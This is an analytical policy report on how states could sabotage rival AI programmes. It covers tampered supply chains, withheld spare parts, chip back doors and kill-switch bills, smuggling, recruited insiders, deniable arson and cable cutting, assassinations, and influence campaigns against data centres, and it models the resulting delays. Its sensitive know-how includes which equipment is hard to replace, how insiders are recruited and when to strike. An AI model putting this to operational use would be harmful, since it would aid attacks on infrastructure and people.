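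The damage from Israel's attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, is not in doubt. On 17 September 2024 thousands of Hezbollah members' pagers exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria, and handheld radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about three thousand. Prime Minister Netanyahu acknowledged two months later that he had approved the pager attack. Press investigations, which relied heavily on unnamed officials, found that Israeli intelligence had used front companies to supply the devices, and that Hezbollah had screened some of them without finding the explosives.

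The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Hungary had made them under licence. Two countries with no part in the conflict therefore had to answer questions about their companies. If a government used one of its own leading manufacturers like this, the damage to that manufacturer would presumably be far worse. Foreign buyers could not trust its products again, and other companies from the same country would probably lose customers too. A government has much less to lose by using an obscure front company, but AI developers do not buy their main chips from obscure companies, though they may well buy cables, cooling parts or power equipment from them.

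Discovery can also help the saboteur. Once the Soviet Union learned that some of its illicit purchases were faulty, it had reason to distrust all of them, including the ones that worked. An AI developer that found one compromised component would likewise have reason to distrust the rest, and might shut down working machines while it looked for other compromised parts.

### Withholding spare parts

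A country can withhold spare parts only if it dominates their supply and can direct the companies that make them. It does not have to touch the buyer's equipment, so an inspection would find nothing. Openly refusing to sell is an export control. Withholding comes closer to sabotage if the supplier passes it off as an ordinary delay, or if the supplier also caused the breakdown that made the part necessary.

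Many critical data-centre components come mostly or exclusively from China, and some are on back order for several years. In the April 2025 study that reported the failed attack on an American data centre, Gladstone AI argues that China would probably delay replacements if an attack disabled an American site, especially if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. According to TIME, Gladstone predicts that delivery times for Chinese generators, transformers and other parts would "lengthen mysteriously".

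Longer delivery times would be a poor warning sign of sabotage, because rising demand also lengthens them, and the boom in data-centre construction has already raised demand. An American customer whose transformer is six months late cannot tell whether Beijing intervened or the factory has too many orders. Beijing could therefore easily deny causing a delay, but Americans could also suspect sabotage where there is none.

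Gladstone AI's study claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The public version redacts the details, so outsiders cannot check whether the attack would work, what the $20,000 covers or the basis for the estimated length of the shutdown. The $20,000 may not include the cost of learning about the site and getting near it. Gladstone AI was arguing for much stronger protection, which gave it some reason to emphasise an alarming case.

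The claim is not absurd, given the waiting lists for some parts. If a $2 billion site has a useful life of five years, losing six to twelve months wastes $200 million to $400 million, or at least 10,000 times the claimed cost of the attack. The multiple depends almost entirely on how long the replacement takes. An operator could make the attack far less worthwhile by keeping a spare transformer.

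The United States has openly considered something similar. Chip factories need regular help from the companies that build their machines, and a bill called the Match Act would originally have stopped the Dutch manufacturer ASML and others from servicing some of the machines that customers in China already have. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 2026 Congress had softened the bill so that companies would need American permission instead. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue that year. A supplier country that withholds service, openly or covertly, gives its customers a strong reason to develop their own machines.

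### Trackers and alleged back doors in AI chips

American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, according to Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* (August 2025). People in the server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The devices were typically in the packaging, but some were reportedly inside the servers, according to Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities had done this, and its sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where.

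The US tracked only selected AI shipments under investigation, to build cases against smugglers. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that US law enforcement has used trackers on other goods for decades. A tracker does not damage a chip, so this was not sabotage. But the tracking does suggest that someone working for the US government can reach AI servers between the factory and the customer, which is the access that tampering requires.

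On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited American experts who had said that technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied the allegation and soon afterwards said its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

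Nvidia would find it hard to prove to a suspicious government that its chips have no back door. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a buyer's tests may miss a function that only a secret command activates. But this lack of proof is not evidence that a back door exists. Nvidia would risk its foreign business by installing one, and one credible discovery by a researcher anywhere in the world would expose it.

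The suspicion alone may have reduced Nvidia's sales. Bloomberg reported, according to Garattoni, that Beijing was advising Chinese companies against using the H20, particularly for government work. Beijing had another motive, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and a security scare encourages them to do so. By late 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland, although it had just made $2.4 billion there in three months from less advanced chips. American export controls explain much of that loss, so the effect of the back-door allegations cannot be determined.

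### Location checks and remote disabling

Members of the US Congress want to make smuggling harder by having exporters verify where AI chips are. A location check leaves a chip running, whereas a remote disabling mechanism, or "kill switch", could stop it. A government that used a kill switch against a rival's AI programme would be committing sabotage.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the round trip was at most 200 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 100 kilometres from the server. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The method works only if the reply comes from the chip itself, so it relies on a secret digital identity inside the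 chip that nobody else can copy.

*The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, says that a location check on a chip would be accurate to about 50 miles. It says that a software update would be enough to add the check, and that the software could not slow the chip down or see what it was computing. This convincingly describes a well-designed location check. But a buyer still has to trust that later updates will not add anything else, and a foreign government that already suspects the supplier has little reason to do so.

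The legislation has become less demanding since May 2025, when Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described Representative Bill Foster's plan for a bill on tracking chips' locations. An earlier version of the Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to study whether chips should have further mechanisms, including ones that degrade their performance or shut them down. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* criticised that version on security grounds. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

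*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is the most detailed recent text. Representative Bill Huizenga offered it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require some means of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to a prohibited country. Inspections at the customer's site, sworn accounts from a trusted company and timed signals would all qualify. Commerce could waive the requirement if it burdened American competitiveness too heavily.

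Huizenga's bill contains a clause on kill switches that does not prohibit manufacturers from adding them, although the Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause says only that nothing in the section directs the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. Anyone worried about sabotage would want an outright ban, but even that would bind only those who obey the law, and an intelligence agency planting a back door would not need the Commerce Department to require it.

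In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which could give a dishonest customer time to prepare. Rehman also notes that the May 2025 version set a 180-day deadline for the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but both observations are clear from the bill's text.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Eastland reports that the act was set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

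On 30 November, Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies each chip's location and authenticity (The Korea Times, *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, 2026). An industry group to which Nvidia belongs had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The software does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The software was running on more than 100,000 chips. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

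### Why smuggled chips are harder to vouch for

China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, is reportedly helping to obtain advanced AI chips. In November 2026, Buckley and Barnes reported in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, for The New York Times, that the ministry had been running a campaign for at least two years to acquire the chips and gather intelligence on the industry. The campaign reportedly included helping Chinese companies smuggle chips into the country, and the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, had reportedly set up a team that answered directly to him. The sources were current and former officials of several governments, who spoke anonymously. Chen has publicly called for a struggle against foreign technology "blockades", which is consistent with the account but does not confirm that his agency is involved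 in smuggling.

A company that buys from an authorised dealer knows roughly who has handled its chips and can ask the manufacturer for help. Smugglers deliberately hide where chips came from. In one case, they replaced Nvidia's labels on chips in a US warehouse with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025). Korea JoongAng Daily reports that servers that turned up in Shanghai in 2026 had first gone to a customer in Malaysia. Every middleman gives a saboteur another opportunity to tamper with the goods or to become the supplier.

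In 2024, a trader in Shenzhen told The New York Times that he had shipped servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to mainland China, and showed it messages arranging a delivery for $103 million (*With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*). A buyer of that many chips could spare some servers to take apart and test the rest for weeks. The buyer could confirm that the chips are fast and reliable, but would find it much harder to rule out a fault that appears only under certain conditions.

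Software that confirms a chip is genuine may also reveal its location, so the owner of a smuggled chip has reason to avoid the manufacturer's checks, even though only the manufacturer could properly verify the chip. The owner may also have to do without official repairs and updates, which leaves known security flaws open to ordinary hackers.

Chinese buyers of smuggled chips are in a similar position to the Soviet buyers in the Farewell case, who bought secretly because they could not buy openly. The CIA could exploit them once it knew what they wanted. If American intelligence knows as much about the Chinese campaign as the anonymous officials suggest, it might have a similar opportunity, but there is no public evidence that it has used it. The smugglers also sell to ordinary businesses, and a saboteur that sells into a grey market has little control over who ends up with the faulty chips.

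Stricter export controls make this kind of sabotage easier by pushing more buyers towards smugglers. They also push Chinese companies to rent computing capacity abroad, as customers of Singapore-based Megaspeed have done. A company that rents servers cannot open them, and has to trust both the data centre's owner and the host country's government.

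## Insiders, deniable physical damage and covert influence

Even if an AI developer inspects every chip it buys, a foreign government could still recruit one of its engineers, hire strangers to set fire to the equipment that supplies its electricity, or secretly encourage opposition to its next data centre. Governments have used all three methods against other targets. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has set back an AI programme with any of them, though there is some evidence of Chinese attempts to turn Americans against data centres.

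### Insiders

The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet in. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who gave the attackers information about the plant and helped get the malware inside. Their sources were anonymous, and the engineer's exact role is still uncertain.

Parts of an AI developer's work are similarly hard to reach from outside. An outsider can plant text on the public web. But *AI Integrity* explains that most of the data for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave, is private. Companies probably also check this data less carefully, because they expect attackers to target the web. The paper rates insider attacks as "moderately likely", based on judgement rather than measurement. Executives are a particular worry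 because they can often override security controls.

The clearest known case of an insider damaging AI training shows no sign of government involvement. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied rumours that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost it tens of millions of dollars, but later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. If an intern could do that much harm, a trained agent in a permanent job could probably do more.

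Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, write that a foreign service can get this kind of access by bribing, blackmailing or seducing an employee, placing its own candidate in a job, or approaching a former employee. The twenty experts they consulted consistently put such human methods at the top of their concerns. The experts were considering the theft of research ideas rather than sabotage, but recruiting someone for either involves much the same steps. The report puts a lone insider in the same class of attacker as ten experienced hackers with a budget of up to $1 million, because defending against either takes a similar investment.

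Recruiting an insider can be cheap. A Chinese company paid Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, $14,800 a month plus bonuses and stock options while he still worked at Google, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). A colleague scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices in California to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* reports that he uploaded more than 500 files about Google's AI infrastructure between May 2022 and May 2023. Google apparently did not notice until December 2023. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

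Saudi Arabia allegedly rewarded two Twitter employees with a designer watch and tens of thousands of dollars for spying on its critics, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Saudis recruited Twitter workers to spy on critics, U.S. says*. A jury later convicted one of them, and the other left the country before prosecutors could charge him.

The OpenAI case of October 2026 is much less clear. On 30 September the company found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company put a camera in the room, and according to the FBI it filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, looking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche calling technology theft "a serious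 threat to our national security". But the only charge was intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

Prosecutors at first told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. They left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A month later they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

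Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on bail on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

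Even if every allegation is true, Alfozan eavesdropped on OpenAI but did not damage anything. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The room was used for meetings about technical research and product plans, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A saboteur would want to know when a large training run will start and who is in charge of it, but nobody has accused Alfozan of wanting the recordings for that. A former AI researcher has suggested that Chinese spies have infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, but Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* notes that he provided no evidence.

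A government with an agent inside a leading developer might decide not to use them for sabotage. An agent who only copies documents can go on for years, whereas ruining a training run invites an investigation that might expose them. The agent's reports are also the best way to find out how close the rival is to success. It would therefore make sense to keep the agent spying until the rival seems close to success, when the developer is also likely to be most careful.

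Developers can limit the damage by giving each employee access to only part of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the central principle for protecting research ideas, but they warn that keeping out the most capable states could also require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Vetting inevitably flags innocent people, and as in any search for something rare, they can far outnumber the real cases. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom work for a foreign service, and its vetting flags 80 per cent of the agents and 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag four agents and about 100 loyal employees.

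A developer that treated all its Chinese-educated researchers as suspects could lose more from resignations than from sabotage, because the loyal ones may be hard to replace. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

The law is also less settled for sabotage than for theft. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. If none is, prosecutors would probably turn to computer-fraud law. According to *AI Integrity*, no court seems to have ruled on whether that law covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave them.

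### Hired saboteurs in Europe

Russia's suspected sabotage campaign in Europe is the best recent evidence of what deniable physical damage can achieve. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), by Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts three Russian attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. By March 2025, AP had counted 59 incidents that Western officials blamed on Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus, but these included cyberattacks, propaganda and espionage. Both counts depend heavily on officials' suspicions. Officials who expect Russian sabotage will notice more of it, so closer attention probably explains some of the increase.

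Russian intelligence officers seldom carry out sabotage themselves, partly because European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officials in 2022. They recruit people through messaging apps and middlemen and pay them for a single job. According to Lithuanian prosecutors, the two Ukrainians behind a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 expected €10,000 and a used car. These recruits may not know who is paying them, so they can tell the police little if caught.

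| Incident | Evidence of a Russian role | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire in London, March 2024 | A British court jailed the organiser, who had acted for the Russian mercenary group Wagner | About £1 million; the warehouse held equipment for Ukraine |
| Estlink 2 power cable in the Baltic Sea, December 2024 | Finland suspected the crew of a tanker carrying Russian oil, but a court ruled that it had no jurisdiction | Cable out of service for about six months; Estonia's lights stayed on |
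| Electricity pylons in Berlin, September 2025 | None made public; an anonymous anarchist letter claimed the attack | About 50,000 customers without power, some for around 60 hours |
| Railway line south-east of Warsaw, November 2025 | Poland accused two Ukrainians of working for Russia and said they had fled to Belarus | A section of track damaged; nobody hurt |

Deniability held up better in the Baltic than in London. In the London case, investigators traced the fire from the people who lit it to the organiser and then to Wagner. In the Baltic case, Finland seized the ship and questioned the crew, but nobody established whether they had meant to drag the anchor. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American and European intelligence officials increasingly thought the recent cable breaks were accidents. A dragged anchor is easier to deny than arson because the crew can blame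 bad weather or bad seamanship, while deniability for a warehouse fire depends on nobody tracing the money.

According to the Berlin letter, the target was a technology park. If the letter is genuine, people with no foreign sponsor are willing to attack the power supply of technology companies. A government could hide its own attack among theirs, or be wrongly blamed for one of them.

Russia apparently aims to weaken European support for Ukraine, but the damage seems far too small to have done so. European governments kept sending weapons, but they had to spend more on police work and naval patrols, and Russia may consider that worthwhile in itself.

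An AI developer could probably cope with most attacks like these. A 60-hour power cut would delay a six-month training run by about 1.4 per cent, plus the time needed to redo work since the last saved snapshot. Cutting an undersea cable would disrupt customers more than training, most of which takes place inside the data centre. A fire that destroyed a large transformer would be much more serious because a replacement takes a long time to arrive. But amateurs are unlikely to know which equipment is hard to replace, and a sponsor that gives them precise instructions creates evidence that could identify it. The attackers who openly struck data centres in wartime did not have this problem because they were willing to take the blame.

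### The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists

The most extreme way to damage a programme through its people is to kill them. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranians linked to the country's nuclear programme and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials considered the head of Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel each time, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement.

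Other governments seem to have known that Israel was responsible. After the killing in January 2012, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton categorically denied any American involvement. A month later NBC News, citing American officials, reported that Israel had trained and armed members of an exiled Iranian opposition group to carry out the attacks. Israel stayed officially silent long after its closest ally had apparently worked this out. It abandoned deniability in June 2025, when it openly killed at least a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, during its war with Iran.

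The earlier killings did not visibly slow uranium enrichment. By the International Atomic Energy Agency's figures, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium more than doubled between early 2010 and early 2012. Abbasi recovered from his wounds and ran Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2011 to 2013. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, much closer to weapons grade, and Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. The killings may have set back weapon design work that inspectors could not see, and may have put some scientists off joining the programme. Neither effect has been measured, so nobody can say how much time Israel gained.

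AI knowledge is probably harder to destroy by killing the people who have it. Only a small group works on the secret part of a weapons programme, but several competing companies employ people who understand how to train a leading model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some research ideas can be passed on in a brief conversation. Such ideas are therefore hard to keep from a spy, and they would usually survive the death of the person who had them. Killing a company's researchers in peacetime would also be murder, and the victims' government would be far more likely to retaliate than over a burnt electrical transformer.

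### The dispute over American data centres

A government could try to slow a rival's AI programme without physical damage by secretly encouraging opposition to the rival's data centres. This is a borderline case of sabotage, and its effects are far harder to establish than those of a fire. Several American companies, campaigners and politicians say China is doing this.

OpenAI has the most direct evidence. On 10 June 2026 it reported that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to originate in China. One cluster produced social media comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs, and its users asked ChatGPT to criticise President Trump without mentioning President Xi.

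According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI considered the operation significant "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion" but because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against AI infrastructure. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in discrediting opposition to them. But it could read the users' prompts, and it did not exaggerate the operation's success. Its account is therefore good evidence that somebody in China tried to influence the debate, though it does not establish who gave the orders.

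The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), a think tank that promotes American computing infrastructure, had made a much broader claim in May. BPI's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) describes a campaign by Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American nonprofits, and foreign billionaires.

The state media part is easy to confirm because the outlets publish under their own names. In October 2025, for instance, China's state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising American energy prices, while China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own data centres. BPI argues that this contrast reveals the purpose of the coverage. It probably does show that Beijing would welcome fewer American data centres, but a broadcast on a state channel is not covert, and BPI itself writes that "none of this is hidden".

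The nonprofits receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and reportedly gave six of them about $278 million between 2017 and 2023. Organisations in his network have supplied roughly a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that campaigns against data centres. BPI infers a link to Beijing from the groups' cooperation with Chinese state media and the similarity of their messages, but much of the material it cites is about export controls on chips. It acknowledges that nobody has charged any group in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who work for foreign governments to register.

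The billionaires are mainly Swiss and British. BPI cites more than $2 billion in foreign-linked gifts to American advocacy groups of all kinds. It also mentions a separate study, which found that 12 groups opposing data centres had received $39 million from foreign donors, about 2 per cent as much. Nothing in BPI's account shows that Beijing had any say over this money.

Senator Cotton wrote his letter to the Justice Department on the day OpenAI published its report. He relied partly on BPI, so the letter does not independently confirm BPI's claims. He wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the Singham network's "ultimate paymaster". BPI traces that phrase to a Delhi police charge sheet, which is an accusation, not a finding. As chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Cotton sees secret intelligence and may know more than he can say in public, but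 he cited published reports in the letter.

Industry groups have gone further and blamed China for waves of hostile posts on social media. The examples in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers and regularly attacks data centres, is based in Bangladesh. These accounts are foreign, but the article gives no evidence that China controls them. Some people run pages like this to earn money from popular subjects. Several of the posts also drew on real news stories, and the industry groups admit that they can't say exactly how many posts come from China and its proxies.

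A Gallup survey in May 2026 found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Even if foreign messages had turned one American in twenty against data centres, which nobody has shown, 66 per cent would still be opposed without them. The opposition also predates most of the activity that BPI describes. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, had counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed by March 2025, seven months before the CGTN video.

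Experts quoted in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) said it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the backlash. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, thought Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave" of existing division. Opponents of data centres go further, saying the industry brings up China to avoid answering them. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA, one of the groups that BPI names, compared it to the old corporate habit of blaming "outside agitators".

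Donaghy has an obvious interest in saying so, but the evidence mostly supports him. Some people in China have tried to encourage the opposition, and Beijing would probably welcome the result. But nobody has measured how many Americans saw their messages, or identified a data centre that was cancelled because of them. A Justice Department investigation might establish who paid for a particular campaign, but it would be much harder to establish how many residents the campaign turned against a data centre.

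## How much time sabotage gains

Whatever method a saboteur chooses, the target can usually rebuild, because its engineers still know how to train a model and copies of earlier models and data usually survive somewhere. Sabotage is therefore best measured by how long it delays the target in reaching a milestone such as superintelligence.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from no detectable delay to two years, because nobody can observe what Iran would have achieved without the attack. Sabotage also gains less time if it slows the attacker's own programme. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories, for example, could hold back both the United States and China without changing the gap between them much, because American developers rely on those chips and smugglers bring some of them into China.

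### How a target recovers

The most obvious remedy when data centres burn down is to install new chips, and the country may already have ordered more for next year than it has lost. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that companies were building or planning nearly 3,000 new data centres in the United States in late 2025. But new capacity doesn't necessarily go to whoever needs it most. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose in a war.

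A country can also concentrate its surviving compute on one project. Much of its compute normally serves customers or trains competing models. If the government moved those chips to the favoured project, that project might lose very little.

More efficient algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer chips. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given result every year, a project that loses half its chips in an attack can match its earlier results after a year, even without replacing any. But researchers find many of these improvements by running experiments, so a developer with few chips left will also improve its algorithms more slowly.

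### A worked example

Suppose a country's compute grows g-fold every year and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If construction continues on schedule, the country will have as much compute as it would have had without the attack, minus the chips it lost. It returns to its pre-attack level after ln(1+f)/ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the attack destroys 90 per cent, recovery takes a little over eight months.

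Without the attack, the country would have had nearly twice as much compute by then, so it is still behind. The table shows the gap, with compute on the day of the attack set to 1.

| Time since the attack | Compute without the attack | Compute after the attack | Distance behind the original path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 years | 1.90 | 1.00 | 8 months |
| 1 year | 2.50 | 1.60 | 6 months |
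| 2 years | 6.25 | 5.35 | 2 months |
| 3 years | 15.63 | 14.73 | Under 1 month |

The delay shrinks over time because the lost chips become a smaller share of what the country would have owned. Destroying nine-tenths of a country's compute delays a milestone by only two months if it was still two years or slightly more away. But the developer also misses two years of experiments on the lost chips. If the milestone depends on all the computation the developer has ever done, rather than on how much it can do at the time, the delay is about four months.

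If growth instead depends on the surviving stock, the country restarts from a tenth of its compute and needs ln(1/(1−f))/ln(g) years to return to its old level, which is about 2.5 years with the same numbers. It stays 2.5 years behind its original path for as long as the growth rate is the same. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year regardless of the attack, the lasting delay would fall to about 1.4 years.

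The on-schedule assumption fits a single attack on data centres that leaves chip factories, electricity suppliers and investors unharmed. Most covert sabotage would probably be like this, because disabling one or two sites does not cancel the orders for the next ones. The assumption of growth from the surviving stock fits a campaign that keeps destroying the same share of everything new, or an attack on a company that pays for new chips with the money its existing chips earn. Neither assumption fits an attack on chip factories very well, because the country keeps the chips it has already installed but gets few new ones until the factories are rebuilt.

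### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* (2026) models the delay from physical strikes, using forecasts instead of invented growth rates. It defines a milestone as an amount of "effective" compute, meaning computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. It combines a forecast of the world's AI chips with data from Epoch AI, a research institute, to estimate how much compute each country will have and how it is spread among sites. The model lowers China's share of the world's compute from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that imports, smuggling and renting compute abroad become harder.

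Another part of the model, taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have more compute. A strike removes compute from the forecast, and the delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach the milestone.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres, with 50 to 90 per cent of today's compute, or the chip supply chain | Attacks on data centres cause little delay. Attacks on the supply chain cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but do much less once the victim has installed the chips it needs |
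| Medium | Both together | The peak delay is not much longer, but attacks remain useful later in development |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 per cent of all new compute every month | The longest delay |

An attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of no more than three years in any of these scenarios. The worked example gives a delay of 2.5 years for an attacker that keeps destroying 90 per cent of everything new. The results are similar partly by chance, because the strike model also includes slower progress in algorithms and the worked example does not.

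Even a delay of a few years would require attacks on several dozen sites, and a single site can contain several buildings and power connections that the attacker would have to hit separately. The United States would find this extremely difficult against China. China would find it harder still against the United States, because it would have more targets and a military less able to strike at such a distance. China would also lose access to some of the Nvidia chips its own developers use.

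The best moment to attack depends on the target. Barzashka argued in the case of Stuxnet that a saboteur should wait until the rival is close to success. That also makes sense for a single attack on data centres, since the delay is longest immediately afterwards and then fades. Destroying chip factories, however, does the most harm years before the rival succeeds. To attack that early, a government would have to start something close to a war with very little evidence that the rival would build anything dangerous.

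### How far the assumptions hold

The strike model assumes that the victim keeps paying for new data centres as before. This seems doubtful, since investors and insurers would presumably be reluctant to back a building that someone may bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* gives some evidence from the Gulf. After Iranian threats and attacks there, insurance became more expensive, and the United Arab Emirates is reportedly reviewing its plan for Stargate UAE, originally a campus of ten square miles. However, a developer can leave the Gulf more easily than an American government can give up on building in America, so public money might replace at least some of the lost private investment.

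The model also assumes that an attack destroys a given share of compute, without estimating how likely the attacker is to succeed. Air defences, bad intelligence or fear of retaliation could make the real damage much smaller. On the other hand, the model covers only the destruction of compute and chip production, and leaves out attacks on power and cooling equipment. Gladstone AI claims that one cheap attack of this kind could close a whole site for six months to a year.

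How quickly algorithms improve is even less certain. The three-year ceiling depends on AI systems speeding up AI research so much that better algorithms make up for missing chips. If they speed it up less, an attack might cause a longer delay because hardware matters more, but superintelligence would also be further away, so there would be less reason to attack. The model also assumes that an improvement helps small and large projects equally. If some improvements only work with enormous amounts of compute, a developer that has lost most of its chips couldn't use them.

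Three years is probably a rough upper limit on the time a large open attack on compute could gain. Covert sabotage would normally gain much less, because it has to avoid mass destruction to stay deniable.

### Attacks that prompt nationalisation

An attack could persuade the victim's government to nationalise AI development. The government would be short of compute, have proof that a foreign power took AI seriously enough to attack, and probably have more public support for emergency powers. In the strike model, nationalisation is very likely after a major attack. In one version, the government immediately gives the leading company 90 per cent of all surviving compute and of everything built later, and the company uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from the medium scenario.

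To see why, suppose the leading company has 20 per cent of the country's compute (an invented figure) and, as the strike model assumes, uses 63 per cent of that for research and 37 per cent to serve customers. Its research then gets 12.6 per cent of the national total. If an attack destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute and the company's research gets nine-tenths of what remains, it still has 9 per cent of the original total, so it has lost less than a third of its compute.

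If construction continues on schedule and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, then a year after the attack the company will have more than four times the research compute it would have had without the attack and nationalisation. The strike model gives a similar result for some attacks on the supply chain alone. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it might frighten Washington into giving the best American developer more compute than that developer would otherwise have had.

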